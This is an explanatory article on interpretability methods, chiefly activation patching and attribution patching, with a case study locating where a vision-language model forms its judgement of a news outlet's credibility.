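# Activation patching and transcoder attribution graphs: finding where a language model makes a judgement, and what an inconclusive search for features means

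## What it means to locate a judgement inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. One routine task is localisation, the search for the part of a model that produces a given behaviour, such as recalling a fact, refusing a request or rating a newspaper as trustworthy. One technique for localisation in language models, activation patching, copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures how much the output changes. Another, the transcoder attribution graph, starts from a partial copy of the model, built from units that are easier to interpret, and traces how those units influence one another and the answer. With either technique, a researcher sometimes looks for a handful of units behind a judgement and finds a great many, each with a small effect.

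Here, a model makes a "judgement" when its answer to a question varies systematically with some property of the input and a researcher can express that answer as a number. The term does not imply that the model believes or deliberates.

### From tokens to an answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vision-language model, which also accepts pictures, turns small patches of the image into tokens as well. At each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory, because each layer adds to it rather than overwriting it.

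Every layer makes two additions. In simplified notation, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the rule that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field is:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of that layer's attention module, and m(ℓ) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Because every layer follows this rule, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention modules and MLPs, so it makes sense to speak of a single component's contribution.

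An attention module moves information between positions. Each of its "heads" computes a set of weights over positions in the sequence and uses them to add a mixture of those positions' contents. An MLP applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. In a screenshot of a news page, the newspaper's name occupies image tokens near the top, while the model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt. The name can affect the answer only if attention carries information about it to that last position. Locating a judgement therefore means specifying a token position as well as a layer.

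At the last position the model converts its final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question the natural summary is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", which is the log-odds readout:

log-odds = z(Yes) − z(No) = ln [ p(Yes) / p(No) ]

Log-odds of zero mean that both answers are equally probable, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Researchers prefer log-odds to probabilities because a large internal change can barely change a probability that is already near 0 or 1. The log-odds are also close to a linear function of the final vector, so the contributions of separate components roughly add up.

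### Reading what a vector holds

Suppose a researcher has the residual stream vector from some middle layer and wants to know what information it contains. The standard first tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to predict a label y from the vector h:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

The researcher supplies the labels, the probe's parameters W and b are fitted to them in training, and g is a fixed output function. If the probe predicts correctly on new inputs, the information is decodable from the vector. Barez and colleagues stress that decodable information is not necessarily used by the model. Later layers may not use it, or the probe may be detecting something else that often occurs with the property of interest.

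Liao and Cao (2026) ran into this problem in *Brand-as-Memory*, a study of how a vision-language model rates news outlets. Their first probe separated high-credibility outlets from low-credibility ones perfectly at every layer, including layer 1, where the model has probably not rated anything yet. A control test explained this result. Probes also learned labels assigned to the outlets at random, with 64% accuracy, so a probe could memorise the label that went with each name. Liao and Cao then set a harder task, predicting a continuous credibility score for an outlet that the probe had never seen. The fit rose through the middle layers and peaked at layer 19 of 28, where the probe explained 79% of the variance.

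That is better evidence, but it still only shows what an outsider can decode. To learn whether the model depends on the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by subtracting the vector's component along the probe's direction and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the information probably mattered. An unchanged answer doesn't rule this out, because the model may hold a redundant copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

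A probe also needs a label in advance. To find out what a model represents without a label, a researcher must first decide what the units of representation are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with the obvious candidates. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Attention heads also tend to be polysemantic, and some representations seem to extend over several layers.

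The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The model would do this by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Every neuron would then help represent many concepts, but the overlap would cause little confusion as long as only a few concepts were active at once. The hypothesis is not settled. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and some concepts appear to take curved or otherwise nonlinear forms that no single direction captures.

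If the hypothesis is roughly right, a good decomposition should look for many directions, only a few of them active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It is a small network with an encoder that turns the vector h into a much longer list of activations z, mostly zeros, and a decoder that rebuilds h from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

loss = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

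A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Each entry in the list is a feature. Its activation measures how strongly it is present, and its direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers also use "feature" for any internal representation of a concept, but from here on it means a unit of a learned dictionary. The vectors in the news-outlet study have 3,584 dimensions, and Liao and Cao's autoencoder has 28,672 features, of which up to 32 can be active at once. People or other language models label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

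This training procedure does not ensure that a given concept gets its own feature. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers sometimes find a single feature, or a small set, that matches the concept they need, but that more often no such set exists. The possible reasons they list include that the dictionary is too small, that its training data were too narrow, and that the model does not use the categories the researcher expected.

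An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder uses the same encoder-decoder structure to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Its features therefore approximate the MLP's computation as a sparse list of rules of the form "when this is present, add that". If the prediction is good, a researcher can replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the effects of individual features through the model. A plain autoencoder does not allow this because it does not describe how the model gets from one state to the next.

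### Four meanings of "where"

Someone who asks where a model makes a judgement may be asking any of four questions, and much confusion comes from answering one and claiming to have answered another.

Asking where a model makes a judgement may mean asking for a layer and a token position. An answer could be that the vector at the last position does not determine the response before layer 19 but does after layer 21. Activation patching produces answers of this kind, and Liao and Cao obtained one for their model.

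An address like this doesn't identify a component. The vector at layer 20 is the sum of a starting vector and forty additions, two from each of the first twenty layers, and any of those layers could have made the decisive one. Research on factual recall went further and traced particular facts to particular MLPs, with enough success that others built editing methods on the result. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into such findings, because large models often process the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism.

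Locating a judgement can also mean finding which direction or features in the activation vector carry it. In well-known work on refusal, researchers averaged the activations on requests that a model refuses and subtracted the average on matched requests that it answers. The resulting direction pushes the model towards or away from refusing, but it may not be the only one that does, and it may not capture everything the model represents about refusal.

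Finally, "where" can mean the whole route from input to output. In the newspaper case, the route might consist of components that recognise the name in the image, others that retrieve what is associated with that name, attention heads that carry the result to the last position, and components there that weigh it against the article's text. Interpretability researchers call such a route a circuit and draw it as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the influences between them. Some circuits describe a capability over a set of prompts, while an attribution graph describes the route for a single prompt.

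Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Liao and Cao found the layers at which their model's judgement becomes established, as well as single features that shift it. But their search for the features that make an outlet's name outweigh the evidence in the article was inconclusive.

### A judgement to locate: the masthead and the evidence

A model is shown an image of a news article and has to say whether the source is credible. The aim is to find out whether its answer depends on the article or on the name at the top of the page.

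Liao and Cao wrote six neutral articles (about a reservoir, a telescope, a battery, coral, a railway and vaccine storage) and rendered each as a screenshot under the mastheads of eight outlets, keeping the article's text identical. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with about seven billion parameters. They showed it each screenshot, asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and told it to reply with a single word. They used the log-odds readout as the score. The table gives the averages over the six articles, next to the factual-reporting scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets on a scale where lower is better.

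| Outlet | Page style | Log-odds of "Yes" | Media Bias/Fact Check score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | broadsheet | +6.32 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | broadsheet | +5.80 | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | broadsheet | +4.42 | 1.8 |
| BBC | broadsheet | +3.91 | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | tabloid | +1.48 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | tabloid | +1.06 | 6.0 |
| The Sun | tabloid | −0.66 | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | tabloid | −4.59 | 8.0 |

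For the same six stories, the odds of "Yes" range from about 550 to 1 in favour to about 100 to 1 against.

The model's order has a rank correlation of 0.88 with professional opinion, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but with only eight outlets the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. In the table, both the model and the rating site put all four broadsheet-style outlets above all four tabloids. Their orders within the tabloids have little in common. The model ranks the Mail above the Mirror and the Mirror above the Sun, while the raters rank these three in the reverse order. A model that separated the two groups but ordered the outlets within each at random would still score 0.76 on average. The results are therefore strong evidence that the model separates reputable from disreputable outlets, but only weak evidence that it grades them finely.

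The reputable outlets always appear in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid layout, so a comparison between the groups changes the layout as well as the masthead. Liao and Cao measured the layouts without a masthead and got +0.41 and −0.58. This difference of about one unit can account for only a small part of the gap. The four tabloids share a layout but still differ by six units among themselves. The effect also appears when the page shows an outlet's logo instead of its name (a range of 7.08), and on real screenshots of seven of the eight sites (9.25).

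To set the outlet against the evidence, Liao and Cao then wrote two more versions of each article. Both contain the same facts and are of nearly the same length. The well-sourced version cites named people and public records in measured language, and the "red-flag" version has anonymous sources, no records and a sensational tone. Crossing the versions with the two groups of outlets gives four average scores:

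| | Well-sourced article | Red-flag article |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Lower-rated outlets | −1.00 | −4.21 |

When outlet and evidence conflict, the model's answer follows the outlet. A badly sourced article under a respected name still gets a "Yes", and a well-sourced one under a tabloid's name gets a "No". The model still uses the evidence, since poor sourcing shifts it towards "No" by 3.29 units for the higher-rated outlets and 3.21 for the lower-rated ones. Because these shifts are almost the same, the effects of outlet and evidence add, and the outlet decides the answer because its effect, nearly six units, is larger. Liao and Cao put the ratio of the two effects at 1.8. The ratio would have been different with cruder red flags or a milder choice of outlets than one that runs down to the National Enquirer.

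The model can tell how well an article is sourced. When Liao and Cao asked instead whether the article cites specific named sources, records or figures, well-sourced articles scored above +2 and red-flag articles around −7, whichever outlet's name was on the page. When they told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore who had published it, the gap between the groups of outlets fell by 89%, from 5.79 units to 0.65. The score for the red-flag article under a respected masthead fell from +1.58 to −6.67.

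Liao and Cao conclude that the model defers to the outlet although it can read the evidence. The claim that it can read the evidence is well supported. Whether it defers depends on how one interprets the question, because the main question asks about the news source, not the article. A person who answered "yes" for Reuters after seeing one shoddy story might not be mistaken. The instruction to consider only the evidence changes the task as well as the model's approach to it. This matters for anyone who wants to call the effect a defect, but it hardly matters for localisation, since patching needs only a large and repeatable effect of the masthead.

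The wording of the question is a more serious concern. Liao and Cao tried five versions. The original gave a range of 10.92 between the best and worst outlet, which matches the main experiment apart from rounding. A version about trust gave a range of 3.30, and its ranking of the outlets agreed with the original ranking at only 0.48. The versions about reliability and factual reporting had ranges of about 4.5 and agreement of 0.88, while a version with the polarity reversed had a range of 3.47 and agreement of 0.52. The masthead has some effect under all five versions, but two agreement figures near 0.5 do not fit Liao and Cao's description of the ordering as stable. Strictly, any result about where the judgement is located is a result about the model's answer to one particular wording of the question.

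### The same preference in text-only models

The masthead effect also occurs with text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models from six providers. The models read pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets, and chose which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, mostly the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets, and where preferences were strong the models largely agreed on them. A further experiment used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping only the outlets' names among the articles shifted which stories the models picked.

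*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a preference can worsen the choices of search agents, models that look up products, hotels or research papers and choose among the results for a user. It compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted only the cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a website the agent favoured and the better item from one it avoided, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the reverse was true, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. When it neither favoured nor avoided either website, it chose the worse item 19% of the time.

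Websites differ in more than their names, so Song and colleagues also swapped the source labels while leaving titles and descriptions unchanged. The same item did better under the favoured label for all twelve models and in all three domains. They then created a new preference by training three models on choices between products from invented shops, one of which had the better product in 80% of cases. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. Models can evidently learn during training to use a source name as a shortcut for quality, which is one plausible origin of the newspaper effect.

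The text-only studies and the screenshot study seem to disagree about how well instructions reduce a model's preference for a source. Khan and colleagues told their models not to favour any news source, but the preference hardly changed, and in some cases it grew. Song and colleagues found that telling agents a shop's web address has no bearing on price had almost no effect, but telling them that the less favoured shop is usually cheap lowered the preference in all five models tested. Liao and Cao's instruction, which worked very well, told the model to disregard the outlet and use the evidence in the article instead, and this may explain the difference. The models, tasks and measures also differ, and no one has yet run the same instructions across all three set-ups.

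Khan and colleagues also compared the preferences models state when asked directly about outlets with those they show when choosing between stories. The match ranged from close to poor, depending on the model and the kind of source. Liao and Cao's readout is a direct question, so the layers they found with it may not be the ones that matter when the same model selects news for a reader.

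## How to run activation patching

A probe can succeed on information that the model does not use for its answer. Liao and Cao's stricter probe, which peaked at layer 19, already detected a usable signal at about layer 16. But when they replaced the layer-16 vector at the last position of one prompt with the vector from a page under a different masthead, the answer hardly changed, so it apparently did not depend on that signal yet.

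That replacement is an activation patch, and it takes three runs of the model. In the donor run, the model processes one prompt and the researcher saves its activations. In the recipient run, it processes a second prompt and the researcher records the output. In the patched run, the model processes the second prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved donor value and lets the later layers recompute. If the output moves towards the donor's, the activation carries something that affects the answer and differs between the two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes the method as an application of causal mediation analysis, in which the researcher sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input. Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

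The procedure leaves many choices open. An early systematic study, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), found that some of these choices change which components look important. It tested models of up to six billion parameters.

### Build the contrast pair

The two prompts determine what a patch can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts from the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching finds the components that deal with the landmark when the donor prompt is "The Louvre is in", and those that represent the prompt's language when the donor is an Italian translation. It misses any component that does the same work on both prompts, such as one that recognises a statement about a location, because the patch replaces that component's output with a nearly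 identical one.

For their main layer curve, Liao and Cao used the Daily Mail as donor and the National Enquirer as recipient. Both outlets have the tabloid layout, and the article was the same in each pair, so only the masthead differed. That rules out the layout as an explanation, but if the model computes something like "this is a tabloid" for both outlets, patching between them cannot reveal it.

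Researchers have made recipient prompts in two main ways. In early work on factual recall, they added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the subject's tokens, which destroys the information without needing a second prompt. The alternative is to replace the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The effect of patching MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement, and across their settings it was two to five times lower.

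Zhang and Nanda studied the difference further with a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 Small had traced this ability to a set of attention heads, including "name movers", which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On normal prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers attended to "John" instead. When they added noise to the second "John", the name movers put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement but only about half of it after noise.

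The noise therefore seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removed the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. They recommend replacement where possible, and noise only when no suitable token of the same length exists.

The choice of which words to change also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching single heads found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They suggest trying several changes.

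One pair of prompts is rarely enough, because any two prompts also differ in accidental ways. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that GPT-2 Small has a bias towards "John" worth about one logit, a third of the total difference in his example. Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results cancels this bias. Liao and Cao averaged over six articles, which guards against quirks of a single story but not of the two outlets.

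### Choose the output measure

Researchers usually measure the effect of a patch with a difference between two logits, such as the log-odds readout. Contributions to this difference roughly add up, so a component that adds one unit gets roughly the same score regardless of what the other components contribute. This isn't true of probabilities. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

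Measuring probabilities can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two such heads in the name task. After the replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they would have missed it using probabilities, but they found both heads using the logit difference.

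Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when a patch moves the right answer ahead of its rivals. Patching a component that contributes a third of the effect may leave accuracy unchanged, while patching one that contributes less may change it if the right answer was already close to first. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such measures more suitable for confirming a circuit than for finding one. To measure how much the whole output distribution changes, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. It registers all changes, including those unrelated to the task.

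The logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve when a patch only damages the model. If a patch into the Enquirer run did so much damage that "Yes" and "No" became equally likely, the readout would rise from −4.59 to 0. The donor's readout is +1.48, so this patch would cover 4.59 of the 6.07 units between the two outlets, about three quarters, without transferring any information about the Daily Mail. An activation from a nearly identical page is less likely than random noise to do that much damage. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well. A real transfer should make both of them resemble the donor's.

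### Choose what to patch

The largest unit researchers commonly patch is the residual stream at one layer and one position. Smaller units, in descending order, are the output of an attention module or MLP, an attention head, and a neuron or dictionary feature. The number of patches grows quickly as the units shrink. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, 25 heads per layer and 6,400 neurons per MLP, so patching each unit separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 4,800 patches for the residual stream, 9,600 for attention and MLP outputs, 120,000 for heads and about 30.7 million for neurons.

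| What one patch replaces | Patches needed to cover the model |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | 4,800 |
| Output of one attention module or MLP at one position | 9,600 |
| Output of one attention head at one position | 120,000 |
| One MLP neuron at one position | about 31 million |

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large units and moving to smaller ones where something turns up.

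Patching the residual stream at every position after a given layer always reproduces the donor's answer, because the later layers take all their input from it. Patching a single position shows whether the information that determines the answer is present there at that layer. In the name task, Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and patched each position in turn. In the early layers, only the patch at that word restored the answer. During layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position without passing through any of the tokens in between.

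Liao and Cao patched only the last position, where the model answers, so their curve shows when the difference between the mastheads reaches that position. It can't show where the information was before that, though the masthead's image tokens are the obvious candidate.

Patching a layer's output, by contrast, leaves the contributions of earlier layers unchanged and tests only what that layer adds. The effects are often small, so some researchers have patched several neighbouring layers together to get a clearer result. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of patching the same MLPs one at a time. The layers may do something jointly that none of them does alone, or the window may stop the recipient's information from re-entering between patches. In either case, the peak measures the effect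 of the whole window rather than that of the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first.

Path patching is more fine-grained still, because it changes only what one chosen component, the receiver, reads from an earlier one, the sender. An ordinary patch to the sender affects everything downstream that reads its output. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the researcher can subtract the sender's original output from the receiver's input alone and add the sender's output from the donor run.

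Suppose patching head A changes the answer, and so does patching a later head B. A might affect the answer only through B, or it might affect the answer directly while B takes A's output as input and amplifies or dampens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching gives the same results in both cases. Patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them, because it has an effect only in the second case. In the news-outlet model, the same method could test whether a head that moves information about the masthead to the last position affects the logits directly or through later MLPs.

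### Choose the direction

Many studies use a "clean" prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a "corrupted" one, on which it doesn't. Patching activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests which activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction, called noising, tests which ones are necessary for it. The two methods can give different results for the same circuit.

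Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron fires if both words are present and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run reveals every part of the circuit, because removing the head's output, the neuron's output or either word breaks the completion. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run reveals only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output works because the neuron had already received both words in the clean run.

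If instead either of two components is enough by itself to produce the behaviour, restoring either one brings it back, so this test identifies both. Removing one changes nothing, because the other still produces the behaviour, and a researcher who only removed components one at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

Neither run in the outlet comparison is corrupted, because the model gives a sensible answer for both newspapers. Liao and Cao's patch from the Daily Mail into the Enquirer tests whether the Mail's vector is enough to make an Enquirer page look more credible, and the reverse patch would test whether the Enquirer's vector is enough to make a Mail page look less credible. If the contributions of the last position and the other positions added up, both patches would give the same transfer, so a difference would show that the contributions interact.

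### Run the sweep and normalise

A sweep repeats the patched run for every layer, position or component of interest. Liao and Cao patched 28 layers for each of six articles, for a total of 168 patched runs. Their model fitted on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

A raw change in log-odds is hard to compare between pairs of outlets, because some are much further apart than others. Liao and Cao therefore divide it by the distance between donor and recipient. For layer ℓ the transfer is:

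T(ℓ) = [ readout(recipient, with the donor's h(ℓ)) − readout(recipient) ] / [ readout(donor) − readout(recipient) ]

Zhang and Nanda normalise their logit differences in the same way. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the donor's answer. Values can fall outside this range, and a negative value means the patch pushed the answer away from the donor's.

For the residual stream at the last position, the transfer must be 0 before the first layer, because the last token is the same in both prompts and no information from the masthead has reached it. After the final layer it must be 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. Both values are known in advance, so only the shape of the curve between them is a finding. A sweep that doesn't give both values probably has a bug.

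The distance in the denominator should be large, so that random error in the patched readout has little effect on the transfer. The Daily Mail and the Daily Mirror are only 0.42 units apart, so an error of 0.2 would change their transfer by about 0.5. The same error would change the transfer between the Mail and the Enquirer by 0.03.

### The curve for the masthead

Multiplying a transfer by the gap between the two outlets' average readouts gives the change in readout. At layer 19, for example, Liao and Cao measured a transfer of 0.37, so the patch raised the Enquirer's readout by about 0.37 × 6.07 = 2.25 units, from −4.59 to −2.34. The readouts and odds below are approximate because they combine an average transfer with average readouts.

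| Layer patched | Transfer | Patched readout | Odds of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no patch | 0 | −4.59 | 1 to 100 |
| 17 | 0.03 | −4.41 | 1 to 82 |
| 18 | 0.05 | −4.29 | 1 to 73 |
| 19 | 0.37 | −2.34 | 1 to 10 |
| 20 | 0.54 | −1.31 | 1 to 3.7 |
| 21 | 0.85 | +0.57 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 24 | 0.90 | +0.87 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 28 | 1.00 | +1.48 | 4.4 to 1 |

The transfer never exceeded 0.01 from layer 1 to layer 16. Four fifths of the transfer appeared between layers 18 and 21, which is why Liao and Cao say that the judgement forms at layers 19 to 21. The curve shows which layers matter, but not which components within them are responsible.

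They also stress that the answer changes sign by layer 21, which depends partly on the choice of outlets. The readout reaches zero when the transfer reaches 4.59/6.07, or 0.76, and with a more trusted donor it would reach zero at a lower transfer. But a patch that merely wrecked the answer would also score 0.76, and the transfer at layer 21 is higher than that. At layers 19 and 20 the numbers alone do not rule out damage, although the smooth rise towards the donor's answer makes damage unlikely.

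The exact starting layer is less certain than the general region. In another comparison of outlets, with 10.4 units between donor and recipient, Liao and Cao measured a transfer of 0.46 at layer 18, compared with 0.05 for the Mail and Enquirer. It then rose to 0.55 at layer 19, 0.86 at layers 20 and 21, and 1.00 at layer 26. Both curves rise steeply in the same part of the network.

Liao and Cao repeated the experiment on InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model from a different family that also has 28 layers. The transfer was zero at 57% of the model's depth, 0.48 at 64%, 0.53 at 68%, 0.76 at 79% and 0.87 at 89%. They place the judgement at 68% (layer 19) and call this essentially the same location as in the first model. Most of the jump had already happened at 64% (layer 18), so the locations match to within a layer or two.

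They describe the two models as independently trained, and so take the match as a sign that the mechanism is general. But the developers of both models started from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, then trained it separately on images and text. The similar location is therefore weaker evidence of a general mechanism than it would be in two unrelated models.

### Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut

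Patching 28 layers takes little compute, but patching every neuron individually takes far more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and each exact patch needs its own run. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in his post of that name, estimates all the effects together.

It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the readout M changes when an activation a changes slightly. If that rate stayed constant all the way from the recipient's activation to the donor's, the effect of a patch would be the size of the change multiplied by the rate:

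estimated effect = (a_donor − a_recipient) · ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken in the recipient run

The dot means multiplying the two vectors element by element and adding up the results. Two forward passes supply the activations. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies the rate for every activation in the model. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole estimate takes about as much as four. Patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL separately would take 120,000 runs for a 100-token prompt, so Nanda calculates a speed-up of about 30,000 times. He presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses that a researcher then checks by other means.

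The assumption of a constant rate works best for small changes. In the name task, Nanda found that the estimates agreed well with exact patches for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. A study like Liao and Cao's would therefore gain little from the shortcut, because it is least accurate for the kind of patch they used and saves little computation when there are only 28 layers to test.

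### How the shortcut fails, and repairs

Kramár and colleagues rank the components by these estimates, then patch the top ones exactly. Overestimates do little harm because exact patching exposes them, but an underestimated component may rank too low to be checked at all. The researchers found two common causes of underestimates.

The first is saturation. The curve that converts attention scores into weights is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a head attends to one of two tokens with a score advantage of 8, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. A patch that lowered the advantage by 10 would cut the weight to 0.12, but because the curve is almost flat at the starting point, the gradient gives an estimated drop of only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key (the vectors from which a head calculates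 its scores) and uses the gradient only for the rest of the calculation. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Say a component raises the readout by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, it gives −4.95, and the estimated total falls to 0.05, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results, which prevents most accidental cancellations. This fix matters less when a researcher has many prompt pairs, because averaging over them also helps.

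AtP\* may still miss important components. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components that did not make the top of the list. They use the results to calculate, at a chosen level of confidence, an upper limit on the effect of any single overlooked component.

Another repair measures the gradient at several points instead of one. This is the integrated-gradients variant. It moves the activation from the recipient's value to the donor's in S steps and averages the gradients along the way:

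estimated effect = (a_donor − a_recipient) · (1/S) Σ ∂M/∂a, summed over the S points

The estimate approaches the exact effect as the number of steps increases, because the sum approaches the integral of the rate of change. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared this method with plain attribution patching and with their own correction, which adds a second-order term for how the rate changes. They traced most of the error to non-linear behaviour in the layers after the patched component. Corrections based only on the curvature at the component made the estimates worse. The table gives each method's average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

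| Model and task | Plain | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

Integrated gradients removed most of the error in GPT-2 but only about a fifth of the error in the next two rows. Zhang and Wang did not run it on the 8-billion-parameter model because they estimated that each task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. Their own method needs less compute but also requires separate backward passes for each head.

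That is hard to justify for attention heads, because patching each head exactly takes only one forward pass. Using one series of steps for all components saves compute again. Some researchers do this by gradually moving the whole input from recipient to donor, but the result no longer estimates the effect of changing one component alone.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches to correct the estimates. They noticed that on a given prompt the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. So they patch a small representative sample exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for all the components they did not measure. They use the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B they made 256 exact measurements per layer, out of as many as 14,336 neurons.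 The average error was 17 to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

The sample has to be representative, because using the median error of the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine tests. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little if you only want a shortlist.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next, so a researcher can learn a component's typical error once and subtract it later. When Zhang and colleagues did this for average effects, the error fell by 75 to 79% on a factual task but rose by 52% on the name task in one model.

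The shortcut can work on one model and fail on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or replacing a word with a synonym, and compared the shortcut's estimates with the exact effects in the layers that generate the robot's movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 it was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero.

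The gradient shortcut's worst errors in π0.5 were effects with the wrong sign. In four layers it estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching found effects from about −0.05 to −0.35. A researcher relying on the estimates would also have thought these layers unimportant. Even ignoring sign, the correlation was still only 0.097, and the rank correlation rose only from 0.097 to 0.25. Because success in one model doesn't guarantee success in the next, it is worth running a sample of exact patches in any new model before relying on a ranking from gradients.

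## What a patching result does and does not establish

Exact patching avoids the errors of the gradient approximation, but researchers can still draw a wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. Liao and Cao conclude from their patches that the credibility judgement forms at layers 19 to 21, and that outlet and evidence affect it through one shared mechanism. Their measurements support only a weaker version of each claim.

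### What the layer curve dates

The transfer at the last position always ends at 1, so its climb at layers 19 to 21 shows only when information about the outlet reaches that position in a form that determines the answer. It doesn't show where the model turned a newspaper's name into a rating.

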